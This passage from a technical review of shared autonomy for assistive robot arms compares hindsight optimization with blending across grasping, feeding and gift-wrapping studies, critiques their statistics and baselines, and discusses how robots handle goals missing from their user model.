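| Time per grasp | Shorter with hindsight optimization | 0.006 |
| Total joystick input | Lower with hindsight optimization | 0.021 |
| Feeling in control | Higher with blending | 0.007 |
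| Would like to use it (1 to 7) | 4.90 for blending, 4.10 for hindsight optimization | Not significant |
| Preferred system (1 = blending, 7 = hindsight optimization) | Mean of 2.90 | Not significant |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equal. The test of how much in control users felt appears only in the 2017 preprint, so Javdani and colleagues ran it on a pattern they had already described. That makes it weaker evidence than the results for time and input, which they had predicted.

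Ten people are too few to settle which system users prefer. Treating the preference ratings as ordinary numbers gives a mean of 2.90, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 4.2. That range includes both a strong preference for blending and no preference.

Participants noticed that hindsight optimization was faster. One said so but still didn't like "feeling it has a mind of it's own". Another disliked it at first but began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. The two methods' scores were closer on whether the robot did what the user wanted than on whether the user felt in control, so for some people the robot moved roughly as they wished even though they didn't feel in charge of it. Javdani and colleagues had expected users to prefer the faster system, because earlier studies had linked shorter times with greater satisfaction even when people gave up some control.

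The recorded movements help explain the split. One participant who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the moving and gave input only to correct it. This person gave no input along the axis in which the assistance moved toward all three objects in any of their three hindsight trials. A participant who preferred blending sometimes pushed against the assistance along that same axis. Javdani and colleagues also calculated what the assistance would have been if the system had known the goal, and this person's inputs opposed that motion too, so better goal inference would not have removed the conflict. The cost function seems to have encoded a different way of reaching the object than this person had in mind, although they still finished faster with hindsight optimization.

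Javdani and colleagues also found that hindsight optimization had a larger advantage in trials that took longer under blending. This trend is weak evidence that the method helps most with difficult grasps, because an unusually slow blending trial raises both the blending time and the difference between the methods. The two would be correlated even if the methods were equally good, with a correlation of about 0.71 if the methods' times were independent and equally variable.

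### Lining up a fork with a bite of food

In the feeding study, a Kinova MICO arm held a fork over a plate with three bites of food. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people, though exclusions left slightly fewer in the analysis. Each participant did five trials with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy. Participants used modal control when they steered.

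Participants succeeded more often with hindsight optimization than with blending, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.0498). With hindsight optimization, they also finished sooner, switched modes less often and gave less joystick input. They liked it better than blending and ranked it higher.

Blending gave no assistance 69% of the time. It took an average of 29.4 seconds to begin helping, while an entire trial with hindsight optimization averaged 18.5 seconds. Planning with the whole belief should provide help early, so this result is the most direct support for the method in either study.

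The other two conditions show why time and effort are not enough to judge a method. Full autonomy needs no joystick input or mode switches, so it would do best on those measures even if the robot brought the wrong bite. Success rate and users' ratings help catch such problems.

### Why the preference differed between the tasks

In the grasping study, participants could use the joysticks to move the hand in all three directions at once without switching modes, but they couldn't rotate it. They could easily make the approach by themselves. Assistance saved them some time, but only by taking over motions they were perhaps happy to make.

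In the feeding study, the hard part was turning the fork toward the food, because this required switching modes. All three bites required this turn, which came before the user's inputs favored any one of them. Blending left the turn to the user, while hindsight optimization could already help with it. Javdani and colleagues think this difference is why participants accepted more assistance in the second study.

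The explanation fits Dragan and Srinivasa's view that people welcome autonomy when a task is hard to do by hand. The two studies can't prove it, because they also differed in the robot, the input device and the participants. A direct test would have the same people use the fork both when it starts out pointing at the food and when it starts out turned away. If the explanation is right, the preference for hindsight optimization should shrink or disappear when the fork starts out pointing at the food.

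### When the camera puts the bite in the wrong place

In the feeding study, the speed of hindsight optimization partly hides a drawback. The camera system sometimes got a bite's position slightly wrong. When a participant steered the fork to the real bite, the assistance pulled it back to the estimated position.

Suppose the camera locates a bite of food one centimeter to the right of its true position. The cost function has a radius of 10 centimeters, and full assistance moves the fork at five centimeters per second. The user corrects the error and lets go of the joystick. One centimeter from the detected position, assistance is at a tenth of its full strength, so the fork starts drifting back at half a centimeter per second. After two seconds, only 0.37 centimeters of the correction remain. The user can prevent the drift by continuing to push, but only if the joystick is in a mode that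 controls left-right movement.

More input from the user doesn't solve the problem. The system's belief covers only which bite the user wants, and the system may already be certain of that. It has no candidate goal at the bite's real position, so it can't learn that the bite is a centimeter to the left.

Blending doesn't avoid this by itself. With a threshold D of 20 centimeters, its confidence is 0.95 one centimeter from the detected position. If α equals the confidence, the user's command makes up only 5% of the motion there. A blending system lets the user make corrections only if the designer limits α near the target.

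With hindsight optimization, the designer can turn assistance off when the arm is closer to the object than the camera's typical error. This leaves the last centimeter to the user, who can see the food. More ambitiously, the designer could treat the object's position as uncertain and shift the estimate when the user steers away from the estimated position and stays at the new one. Either change would need its own test, because a tremor or a pause could look like a correction.

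### How strong a baseline was the blending system?

With the distance rule, the blending system would do nothing until the hand was close enough, even if the predictor was certain of the goal. The 2015 paper by Javdani and colleagues gives neither the value of D nor the curve that turned confidence into assistance, so readers can't tell whether other settings would have reduced the gap.

Much of the advantage may come from starting early rather than from averaging over the goals. In the two-cup example, suppose the belief is even and the user gives no input for one step. If the system also waits, the expected total cost is 6, because it wastes one step and still has 5 units to go. If it heads straight for a cup chosen at random, the expected cost is 5.41. If it moves straight ahead, as hindsight optimization does, the expected cost is 5.24. Hindsight optimization therefore saves 0.76 units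 compared with waiting, but picking a cup at random and starting immediately would save 0.59 of those units. The advantage of averaging would be larger nearer the cups, where a wrong guess takes longer to undo.

A fairer baseline would calculate confidence from the belief about the user's goal instead of from distance, but that confidence would probably also have stayed low during the approach to the plate. The evaluation lacks a comparison with a system that always assists toward the most likely goal, however uncertain that goal is.

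*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, shows how much the choice of blending rule can matter. It tested three rules for combining a person's gamepad commands with those of a pretrained robot policy while the person was steering. One mixed the two equally, one gave the person full control, and one gave the robot more weight the more its direction agreed with the person's. Under all three, the robot continued alone whenever the person stopped steering.

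| Method | Success in simulation | Success with a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal mix | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Full control while steering | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Weight set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

In simulation, the equal mix was no better than unassisted control, while the agreement rule raised success by 31 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues suspect the equal mix did poorly because one task required people to steer against the robot policy for a long time. With the real arm, the rule that let people override the robot completely worked best. A new method could therefore look much better or only slightly better than blending, depending on which blending rule researchers compare it with. The study did not include hindsight optimization, and its system didn't have to infer the goal, so its numbers can't be applied to the feeding task.

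### The shared cost function

Both systems in the grasping study used the same goal predictor. This was a good choice because if one system had predicted the goal more accurately, the comparison could not have separated the effect of better prediction from the effect of better assistance.

An error in the shared cost function can mislead the predictor in both systems, but the hindsight system also uses the function to move the arm from the start, when the blending system is still inactive. A poor cost function would therefore bother users of hindsight optimization for longer. The participant who pushed against the assistance even for the known goal is a likely example. A better cost function might have made hindsight optimization more popular without any change to the planning.

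The designers could also adjust the cost function until their own method worked well. Researchers who set up a baseline to compare with their own method usually know their own method better, and an independent group would be less likely to leave the blending baseline with poor settings. Nothing suggests that the designers weakened blending on purpose.

### Numbers and participants

Ten people were enough to detect the difference in grasping time because it was large and fairly consistent, with a mean about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the differences across participants. The mean preference rating was only about 0.6 standard deviations from neutral, in the direction of blending. A study would need about two dozen participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that strong, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that users had no preference.

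The success result in the feeding study is fragile for a different reason. Each person had only five trials per method, so their success rate could take only six values, from none to all five. A different outcome in a single trial could have moved the p-value from 0.0498 to above 0.05. The result is therefore less certain than the shorter times, but narrowly passing the threshold is not a reason to discard it.

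Javdani and colleagues also give two different p-values for the difference in joystick input between blending and direct control, 0.026 in the text and 0.004 in the table. Both are below 0.05, so the conclusion doesn't change, and the comparison between blending and hindsight optimization isn't affected. But the mismatch makes the exact figures a little less trustworthy, particularly one as close to the 0.05 threshold as 0.0498.

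None of the participants in the feeding study had the disabilities that lead people to use such an arm, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone who has trouble pressing the mode button would gain more from a system that turns the fork, but someone who has used an arm for years may switch modes easily and care more about staying in control. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall with 17 participants, including four with spinal cord injuries, in which some people chose to keep control rather than get the best performance.

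A study with the intended users may also need to last longer than one session. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people used the electrical activity of their muscles to control a mobile robot in their homes. In a task with a cup, completion times trended down by about 33 seconds per day under direct control and 55 with automatic alignment. By the last day, shared autonomy was faster than direct control at about the same workload, so a test on the first day alone could have underestimated it.

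The benefit in that study also depended on the task, and was largest when the robot had to cross several rooms and line up with distant objects. When users could see the robot well, manual control was sometimes just as efficient. This agrees with the contrast between grasping and feeding, where people most welcomed help with the part they found hard to do themselves.

### Few direct comparisons since

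Later studies have seldom compared hindsight optimization and blending directly. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) compares them in simulation, using a program that searches for situations in which a method performs badly. The program varied the positions of a goal object and an obstacle, and how far a simulated user strayed from the shortest safe path. It sorted the cases by the distance between the objects, the size of the user's errors and whether the robot hit the obstacle, and kept the slowest case it found for each combination.

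Blending led to many collisions, some of them even when the user was nearly perfect. They happened when the user steered around one side of the obstacle and the robot around the other, as Trautman had predicted. Hindsight optimization had almost no collisions, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute those few to simulator delays. In cases without a collision, blending took 7.95 seconds on average and hindsight optimization took 6.70.

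This comparison has limited relevance to planning with a belief because the simulation had only one goal, so neither system had anything to infer and confidence was always 1. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a "timid" blending rule, which gave the robot's command a weight of 0.6 at that confidence. They point out that an "aggressive" rule, which gives the robot full control once confidence reaches 0.4, would have been identical to hindsight optimization here. The collisions are therefore evidence against mixing the two commands, and the aggressive rule would have prevented them.

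They say the hindsight system had no collisions because it used the user's inputs only as evidence and the robot's own policy determined its motion. That doesn't fit the fast version that Javdani and colleagues tested with people, in which the robot carries out the user's motion plus a correction. The same paper describes the public software as adding the two motions when it analyzes other failures. This simulation therefore doesn't prove that a system that adds them is safe near obstacles.

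The average times also need some caution because they cover only the slowest cases the program found, not typical trials, and the two methods had different sets of cases. The simulated user also pushed more and more gently as the hand approached each point on its path. Blending these weak commands into the motion slows the robot, so part of the difference comes from how the researchers simulated the user. When the goal was exactly behind the obstacle, hindsight optimization sometimes made the robot alternate between moving into a grasping position and backing away from the obstacle until time ran out.

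Most studies from 2024 to 2026 did not compare hindsight optimization with predict-then-blend. Chen and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and the paper on BRACE all tested new methods without comparing them with hindsight optimization. The direct evidence from people steering a robot still comes mainly from the 33 participants in Javdani and colleagues' two studies.

### What to measure

No single measure is enough to compare assistance methods, since each can favor a system that users wouldn't want.

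| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Whether people achieve what they set out to do | A few trials per person give only a rough estimate |
| Completion time | Speed | Leaving out failures can favor a method that succeeds only in easy trials |
| Time before the first assistance | How early the system helps | Early assistance may be toward the wrong goal |
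| Joystick input | How much people have to steer | A robot that ignores its user scores best |
| Mode switches | One of the most tedious parts of steering | One switch may be much harder for some users than for others |
| Input against the assistance | How often people fight the robot | The figure also falls when people give up |
| Workload questionnaire | How demanding the task feels | People may rate an easy but unhelpful system well |
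| Forced ranking | Which method people would choose | It doesn't say how much better the first choice is |

Completion times can mislead when they cover only successful trials. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the robot policy alone took 13.3 seconds in successful trials, less than any method that involved a person, but it succeeded only 8.3% of the time. One remedy is to report the share of all trials finished within 10, 20 or 30 seconds, because a failed trial then counts against the method at every time limit.

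Dividing the time into stages also helps. Chen and colleagues recorded both the total time and the time people spent on fine adjustments near the target. For the feeding task, separately timing how people turn the fork, move it over the plate and line it up with the bite would show where each method saves time, and whether a system brings the fork to the plate quickly but makes the last centimeter harder.

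### How to run a fair comparison

A new study of the two methods could avoid most of these weaknesses with a few changes:

1. Tune the blending system with pilot users before the study. The researchers should try several thresholds and blending rules, choose the best, and report the settings. They should spend the same effort on the cost function for hindsight optimization.
2. Add a system that always assists toward the most likely goal. Comparing it with blending would show the benefit of starting early, and comparing it with hindsight optimization would show the benefit of using the whole belief.
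3. Keep everything else the same. All systems should have the same predictor, the same list of goals, the same maximum speed and the same collision check. Otherwise, a faster motor command could look like better planning.
4. Choose layouts that are hard for each method. Some should require a difficult rotation before the goal is clear, and others should need no rotation at all. One object should sometimes stand behind another, because Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that hindsight optimization could then stop at the nearer object. Small, deliberate errors in the detected positions would show how easily people can correct each system.
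5. Decide the number of participants from the smallest difference that would matter. For a preference as strong as the one in the grasping study, this means about two dozen people. The researchers should name the main measures and tests beforehand, so that a result just below 0.05 can't become the headline after the fact.
6. Count failures. In the grasping study, people repeated a trial if they knocked the object over or closed the hand too early. There were two failures with each method, so this probably didn't change the outcome. In a harder task, it could hide a method's worst moments and give people extra practice with it.
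7. Separate the method from practice. Varying the order of the methods helps, but it doesn't show whether people get better with a system over time. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) dealt with this by adding a second group of ten people. The first group used a system that learned from experience, and the second used a version that stayed the same. If only practice mattered, both groups would have improved equally.
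8. Hide which method is running, as far as possible. Zhou and colleagues didn't tell participants which blending rule was active, and had them rank the methods at the end. With hindsight optimization, people will notice the early assistance, but neutral names at least keep them from knowing which system the researchers built.
9. Include people who would use the arm in daily life, and let them use it for several days. Even one person can reveal a problem that able-bodied participants don't have. Zhou and colleagues added a case study of an experienced user with quadriplegia, who tested the system at home. His or her success rate was as good as with direct control or better, and the tasks took less time. A single case can't show how common that result would be, so the researchers should report each such participant separately instead of folding them into an average.

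## When the person works beside the robot

In teleoperation, the user and the system move one robot toward one goal. When a person works beside a robot, the two move separately. The robot should usually stay away from whatever the person is reaching for, so the system still has to infer the person's goal, but in order to pursue a different one. *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) adapted the method to this case and tested it on gift wrapping, with a person tying ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them.

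### Pairs of goals that conflict

The user and the robot each have a list of goals to complete eventually. Write g for the user's present goal and r for one of the robot's goals. The designer lists the pairs that the two can't pursue at the same time:

R = {(g, r) : the robot can't pursue r while the user pursues g}

For gift wrapping, this restriction set contains each box paired with itself, because the robot's hand gets in the way of anyone tying a bow on the same box. In a tighter space, the designer could add pairs of neighboring boxes.

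If the system knew the user's goal, the robot could pursue any goal outside the restriction set. Its cost is therefore the lowest cost among those goals:

C_g(x, a) = min C_r(x, a), over every r with (g, r) not in R

V_g(x) = min V_r(x), over the same r

This is the rule for grasp poses on a cup, with the permitted boxes in place of the poses. The user's input u has dropped out of the cost because it no longer moves the robot. The system then averages over the belief, as in teleoperation:

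a* = argminₐ Σ_g b(g) [ C_g(x, a) + V_g(x′) ]

When the robot finishes a goal, the system removes that goal from the robot's list and starts again. The formula doesn't cover the case where the user is busy with the only box the robot still has to stamp, so the designer needs a separate rule, such as having the robot wait.

The evidence about g comes from the path of the user's hand, which a camera tracks. Pellegrinelli and colleagues use the shortcut based on the start and current positions. It creates no feedback loop here, because the robot doesn't move the user's hand. The shortcut assumes a fixed goal, so the system has to begin a new path when the user moves on to another box.

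### Four boxes in a row

In another made-up example, four boxes stand in a row, one unit apart, and the robot's hand starts two units behind the middle of the row. Boxes 2 and 3 are 2.06 units from the hand, and boxes 1 and 4 are 2.5 units away. Each step moves the hand one unit and has a cost of 1. The user is reaching toward the left end of the row, so the belief is 0.45 each for boxes 1 and 2 and 0.05 each for boxes 3 and 4. The table gives Q for several first steps.

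| First step | User wants box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Average under the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward box 2 | 2.06 | 2.27 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Straight ahead | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Toward box 3 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.27 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| Toward box 4 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| Wait | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.06 |

The robot starts toward box 3, which is free whether the user wants box 1 or box 2. If the user turns out to want box 3, the robot can switch to box 2 after its first step and lose only 0.21 units.

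The older approach is predict-then-act, in which the robot waits for a confident prediction of the user's goal and then commits to a goal of its own. With a threshold of 50%, it would wait here. Suppose the user's next hand movement raises the probability that they want box 1 to 50% and leaves box 2 at 45%. The robot now rules out box 1 for itself and ignores the probabilities of the other boxes. Box 2 is as close as box 3, so the robot might choose box 2, with a 45% chance of getting in the user's way.

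Uncertainty does little harm while there are boxes to spare. Even if all four boxes are equally likely, a first step toward box 2 or box 3 has an average Q of 2.11. Uncertainty matters more when only boxes 2 and 3 are left, because the robot must take the one the user doesn't want. If it thinks the user is equally likely to want either one, the sideways pulls cancel, as they do between the two cups, and the robot moves straight ahead.

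The restriction set determines which goals the robot can make progress on, but it doesn't keep the robot away from a box the user might want. Suppose the robot's hand is between boxes 2 and 3, slightly closer to box 3. There is a 40% chance that the user wants box 3 and a 60% chance that they want box 1 or box 4. The pull toward box 3 is 0.6 and the pull toward box 2 is 0.4, so the robot moves toward box 3 even though box 2 is certainly free. Hindsight optimization allows this because it assumes the robot will learn the goal at the next step and turn around in time. To prevent contact, a designer should add a penalty for coming close to the user's hand.

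### Why the robot can't probe for the goal

Pellegrinelli and colleagues assume that the user's movements don't depend on the robot's actions. Information about the user's goal would still be useful, but the system gets the same evidence at the same time whichever action the robot takes. An information bonus would therefore favor every action by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

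In teleoperation, the user's next input starts from wherever the robot is, so moving the robot can make that input more informative. At a shared table, the user's next movement starts from the position of their own hand, which the robot can't influence in this model.

Hindsight optimization therefore loses nothing here by never acting to gather information. It is still an approximation, because the evidence may arrive after the next step, when turning around is harder.

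Real people do react to a robot beside them. Someone who sees its hand over box 3 will probably tie a different bow first. Ghose and colleagues used such reactions in their cooking task, where the robot's choice of ingredient could lead the user to take a step that revealed the intended meal. Pellegrinelli and colleagues suggest, as future work, predicting how the robot's motion affects which goal the user chooses.

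### The gift-wrapping study

Pellegrinelli and colleagues recruited 28 people to work with HERB, a mobile robot with two arms. Four boxes stood in a row between the participant and the robot, each with a ribbon underneath. The participant tied a bow around each box, and the robot stamped each one with a marker. Both could take the boxes in any order. The experimenters didn't tell participants to avoid the robot, but its hand made it hard to tie a bow on the box being stamped.

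Every participant worked with three methods, and the order of the methods varied:

- With the fixed order, the robot stamped the boxes in a random sequence chosen at the start and ignored the user.
- With predict-then-act, the robot waited until one box had a probability of 50%, chose a different box and stamped it. It stopped monitoring the user's goal once it had chosen.
- With hindsight optimization, the robot updated its belief and adjusted its motion throughout.

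The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimeters of the user's, even if the two didn't touch. They excluded two people who hadn't followed directions, and left another five out of the distance measurements because the camera had lost track of them.

| Measure | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the robot needed | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
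| Time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Average rating without a collision (1 to 7) | 5.63 | 5.39 | 5.31 |
| Average rating with a collision (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.88 | None occurred |

The robot spent no time in collision with hindsight optimization, compared with 0.44% of the trial with predict-then-act (p = 0.033), or about a quarter of a second in a one-minute trial. The number of trials with collisions is more informative. In eight trials, only one of the methods caused a collision, and each time it was predict-then-act. If the two methods were equally likely to cause collisions, all eight would involve the same method in about one study in 128. The smallest distance between the hands did not differ significantly between the methods.

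Users were idle for 0.46 seconds with hindsight optimization and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order, a significant difference. Idle time counted only while the robot was still working. The hindsight robot worked longest, so its users had the most time in which to be idle, which makes the low figure more convincing. The abstracts of the 2016 paper and of Javdani and colleagues' 2018 journal paper both list reduced idle time as an advantage over predict-then-act, but the 2016 tests found a significant reduction only relative to the fixed order.

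The saving of about 1.2 seconds is also small compared with the time hindsight optimization added. The robot took 18.2 seconds longer than with the fixed order, and the whole job took 7.3 seconds longer. With the fixed order, the robot usually finished well before the user, so it could have worked somewhat more slowly without delaying the job. Hindsight optimization slowed it beyond that point, so the robot's finishing time then determined how long the job took.

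Pellegrinelli and colleagues report that total time was significantly shorter with the fixed order than with either of the other methods, which did not differ significantly from each other. The significant difference from predict-then-act is hard to reconcile with their own numbers, because a gap of 2.0 seconds is too small to be significant for 26 people, given how much the times varied. They also suggest that users worked faster with hindsight optimization and so made up for some of the robot's delay, but users' own times did not differ significantly.

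Each rating was the average of the answers to eight questions about safety and collaboration. Ratings were significantly lower in trials with a collision (p = 0.018), but apart from collisions, the method made no significant difference (p = 0.733). Over all trials, the average ratings were close, at 5.08 for the fixed order, 5.23 for predict-then-act and 5.31 for hindsight optimization. Pellegrinelli and colleagues argue that their method should please users because it prevents collisions. That is plausible, but collisions were not randomly assigned, and people who reached boldly across the robot's path may also have judged it differently.

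### Better planning or different motion?

The predict-then-act robot stopped monitoring the user once it had committed to a box, so it kept going even if the user then moved to the same box. A robot that repeated its prediction during the motion could have turned away, even if it considered only the most likely goal each time. The study therefore supports continuing to monitor the user, but it can't show how much planning over the whole belief adds.

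The methods also used different motion planners. CHOMP, which optimizes a whole trajectory, planned the robot's motion for the fixed order and predict-then-act, while hindsight optimization chose the motion step by step. Predict-then-act took 10.3 seconds longer than the fixed order, presumably because it had to wait for a confident prediction before each box. Hindsight optimization didn't need to wait, yet it took another 7.9 seconds. Its motion must have been considerably slower or less direct, and Pellegrinelli and colleagues say continual replanning slowed it down.

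Slower motion could itself reduce collisions by giving people more time to see where the robot is going and move their hands. To test whether the robot avoided its users or they avoided it, researchers could compare two robots that use the same step-by-step controller, move at the same speed and monitor the user throughout. One would average over the belief, and the other would avoid only the most likely box. The difference should be largest when few boxes are left or when the user reaches between two of them.

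### Shared workspaces since then

More recent systems also plan over a belief about the goals of someone working nearby, but their tests don't settle this question. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that brings parts to a worker assembling one of two kinds of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter for insects. The two kinds share four parts, and each needs two more of its own. The robot doesn't know which kind the worker is building, which parts are missing or how far along the work is.

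Their planner searches the POMDP during the task, so it can account for the value of information. Bringing a part without enough information carries a penalty of 10, and an observation carries a penalty of 0.5. With these penalties, the robot often brings parts common to both hotels first and waits before fetching any that suit only one. In one simulated scenario, it brought a missing yellow part that either hotel needed, watched the worker, then brought the dark green part for the right hotel. It left the black part, which was for the other hotel, in storage.

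The robot completed this scenario with a simulated worker in all 20 runs. The average run took 344 seconds, and the worker spent 227 of them waiting for parts because planning and the robot's movements were slow. When every part that could distinguish the hotels was missing, the robot brought one and watched whether the worker used it. This probe works because this model lets the robot's deliveries affect what the worker does next. The tests didn't include a predict-then-act robot for comparison, so they don't show whether the belief was worth the computation.

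*Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) used hindsight optimization in a simulated kitchen, where the robot holds a belief about the user's next subtask. The user model includes what the user can see. The planner simulates several random moves before it estimates the remaining cost, to find moves that bring the robot into the user's view. The robot may then carry an onion beside the user for three time steps before putting it down, so that the user sees it and doesn't fetch another.

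Twenty-seven people worked with this robot and with one that used the same planner but assumed the user could see everything. In one kitchen, participants interrupted their own actions significantly less often with the first robot, and their knowledge of the kitchen's state was significantly more accurate. In a kitchen built around an island, where people could see most things, neither difference was significant. Some participants found the robot's movements confusing. Both robots planned over a belief, so the study measures the benefit of a better user model.

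A robot can track a belief without planning with it. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm that presses connectors together after a person has aligned them. The arm updates its belief 30 times a second, but it schedules a push only after the probability of one location has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds. Waiting does little harm here because the arm can't press the parts together until they are aligned. While the arm works on its own, a separate rule steers its hand away from the person's wrist. A similar rule might have prevented many of the predict-then-act robot's collisions in the gift-wrapping study without any planning over the belief.

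## When the model of the user is wrong

Every method so far relies on a model of the user, which consists of a list of goals, a cost function for each goal, a rationality parameter, and the assumption that the user has one fixed goal and ignores the assistance. An error in any of these can make the robot work against the user. The failures look alike but need different repairs. For example, lowering the rationality parameter can help the model allow for a user's tremor, but it doesn't help when the cup the user wants is missing from the list of goals.

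### A third cup that is not on the list

In the made-up two-cup example, suppose there is a third cup, C, at (0, 5), directly to the left of the gripper. The system's list of possible goals contains only cups A and B. The user wants cup C and pushes left at every step, and for now only the user's inputs move the gripper. The table uses the approximate user model. The extra cost for a cup is the length of the path so far plus the length of the best route from there to the cup, minus the length of the best route to it from the start.

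| Units moved left | Extra cost if the goal is A | Extra cost if the goal is B | Belief in cup A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.66 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 3.40 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 5.21 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 3.12 | 7.06 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 8.94 | 0.99 |

The user steers perfectly, yet the system becomes almost certain of the wrong cup. Going five units to the left is a poor route to cup A, with a weight of exp(−4.47), or about 0.011, compared with 1 for a perfect route. For cup B, the weight is only about 0.0001. Bayes' rule divides each weight by the sum over the listed cups, so the probabilities of A and B add up to one even when the inputs fit neither cup well. Only the ratio between the weights matters, and it favors A by about 88 to 1. If cup C had been on the list with the same initial probability, the system would now assign 0.99 to C and 0.01 to A.

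More input makes the error worse, because each push widens the ratio. The belief's entropy also falls, so a system that sets its level of autonomy by entropy would take more control. At (0, 3), hindsight optimization would pull the gripper toward cup A with a strength of 0.98, at right angles to the direction the user is steering.

Belsare and colleagues saw this happen on a real robot arm. In their third task, the object missing from the baseline's list stood between two listed objects, close to both, so the baseline always assigned high confidence to a wrong object. It alternated between the two while the user steered for the unlisted one, and people did significantly worse with it than with no assistance. One participant thought the task was impossible and said the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". Belsare and her co-authors think users could overcome the assistance only because its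 weight never exceeded 0.8.

### A confidence for each goal

The system can avoid this error by measuring how well each goal explains the inputs before it compares the goals with each other. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, do this with the rationality parameter β. Most systems fix β in advance. Zurek and his co-authors estimate a separate value for each goal and treat it as the system's situational confidence in that goal:

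β̂_g = t k / (2 (λ + extra cost under g))

Here t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions of the input, and λ is a positive constant that keeps the confidence finite when the extra cost is zero. Dividing by the extra cost per step allows for the motion that even a good user wastes as time passes.

With k = 2 and λ = 1, the confidence in cup A never rises above 1.00 while the user heads for cup C, although the belief in cup A climbs to 0.99. If the user headed straight for cup A, the confidence would be 2 after two steps and 4 after four.

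The robot then blends the user's input with assistance toward the most likely goal, and the user's input has a weight of

min(1, 1/β̂)

The user heading for cup C therefore keeps full control throughout. When the user is heading for cup A, assistance makes up half of the motion after two steps and three quarters after four.

The cutoff of 1 depends on the unit of cost. If every step in the example cost 0.5 instead of 1, the confidence in cup A after five steps toward cup C would be about 1.55, and the robot would take over 35% of the motion. A designer who copies the formula has to check it against recordings from the new system.

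When the system's confidence in every goal on its list is below a threshold, it treats the real goal as missing. It prompts for demonstrations, learns a cost function from them by inverse optimal control with a neural network, and adds that function to the list. Since each entry is a cost function, the list can include skills such as pouring as well as places to reach.

Eleven people tested the method, CASA, by using a keyboard to control a simulated JACO arm. They moved the arm to a listed goal, moved it to an unlisted goal, and poured from a cup at an unlisted place. The baseline was predict-then-blend with the distance rule. Zurek and colleagues had first tried a rule based on the belief about the user's goal, but the probability of one wrong goal rose to 1 almost at once, which left the user with no control. The table compares CASA with blending before CASA had learned the new tasks.

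| Task | Keys pressed | Error in the path | Smoothness of the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Unknown goal | Fewer | Smaller | Smoother |
| Unknown skill | Fewer | Smaller | Blending looked smoother |

The differences in keys pressed and path error were both significant when the two unknown tasks were combined. Blending looked smoother in the pouring task because it drove people to a wrong goal and kept them from pouring. Smoothness is therefore a poor measure of assistance unless the study also checks whether people finished the task.

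For a known goal, CASA was significantly better than no assistance. For the unknown tasks, it was about as good as no assistance, which is the best result possible from handing control back to the user. Each participant then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task. With the learned cost functions, participants needed less effort with CASA than without assistance in both tasks, and the pouring was more efficient. Some of that gain could come from practice, because participants had done each task several more times by then.

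Users rated every method poorly in the unknown tasks until CASA had learned them. A system that leaves control to the user may avoid harm, but people don't experience that as help. *SARI* (2022) describes a similar system on a real arm that learns from ordinary use instead of requested demonstrations. The system left new tasks to the user at first and could partly automate them after three to six repetitions. In a drawer task, users' effort was significantly lower after six repetitions, and learning new tasks did not noticeably worsen the system's help with old ones.

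### Telling a missing goal from a poor user model

Zurek and colleagues built on *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can consider, and misspecification here means that none of them is close to what the person wants. A belief over these objectives can't reveal the problem, just as a belief over cups A and B can't reveal that the person wants cup C.

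Bobu and her co-authors therefore maintain a joint belief over the objective, θ, and the rationality parameter:

b_new(θ, β) ∝ p(u | x, θ, β) b(θ, β)

If the most likely β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot raises a flag.

Twelve people guided a JACO arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's objectives could combine three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, the robot's belief spread over all the objectives at the lowest values of β.

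The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a listed one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. An unlisted cup directly behind cup A would cause the same mistake in shared autonomy, because the straight route to it runs through A. No measure of how well a listed goal explains the inputs can distinguish the two cups until the user moves past cup A.

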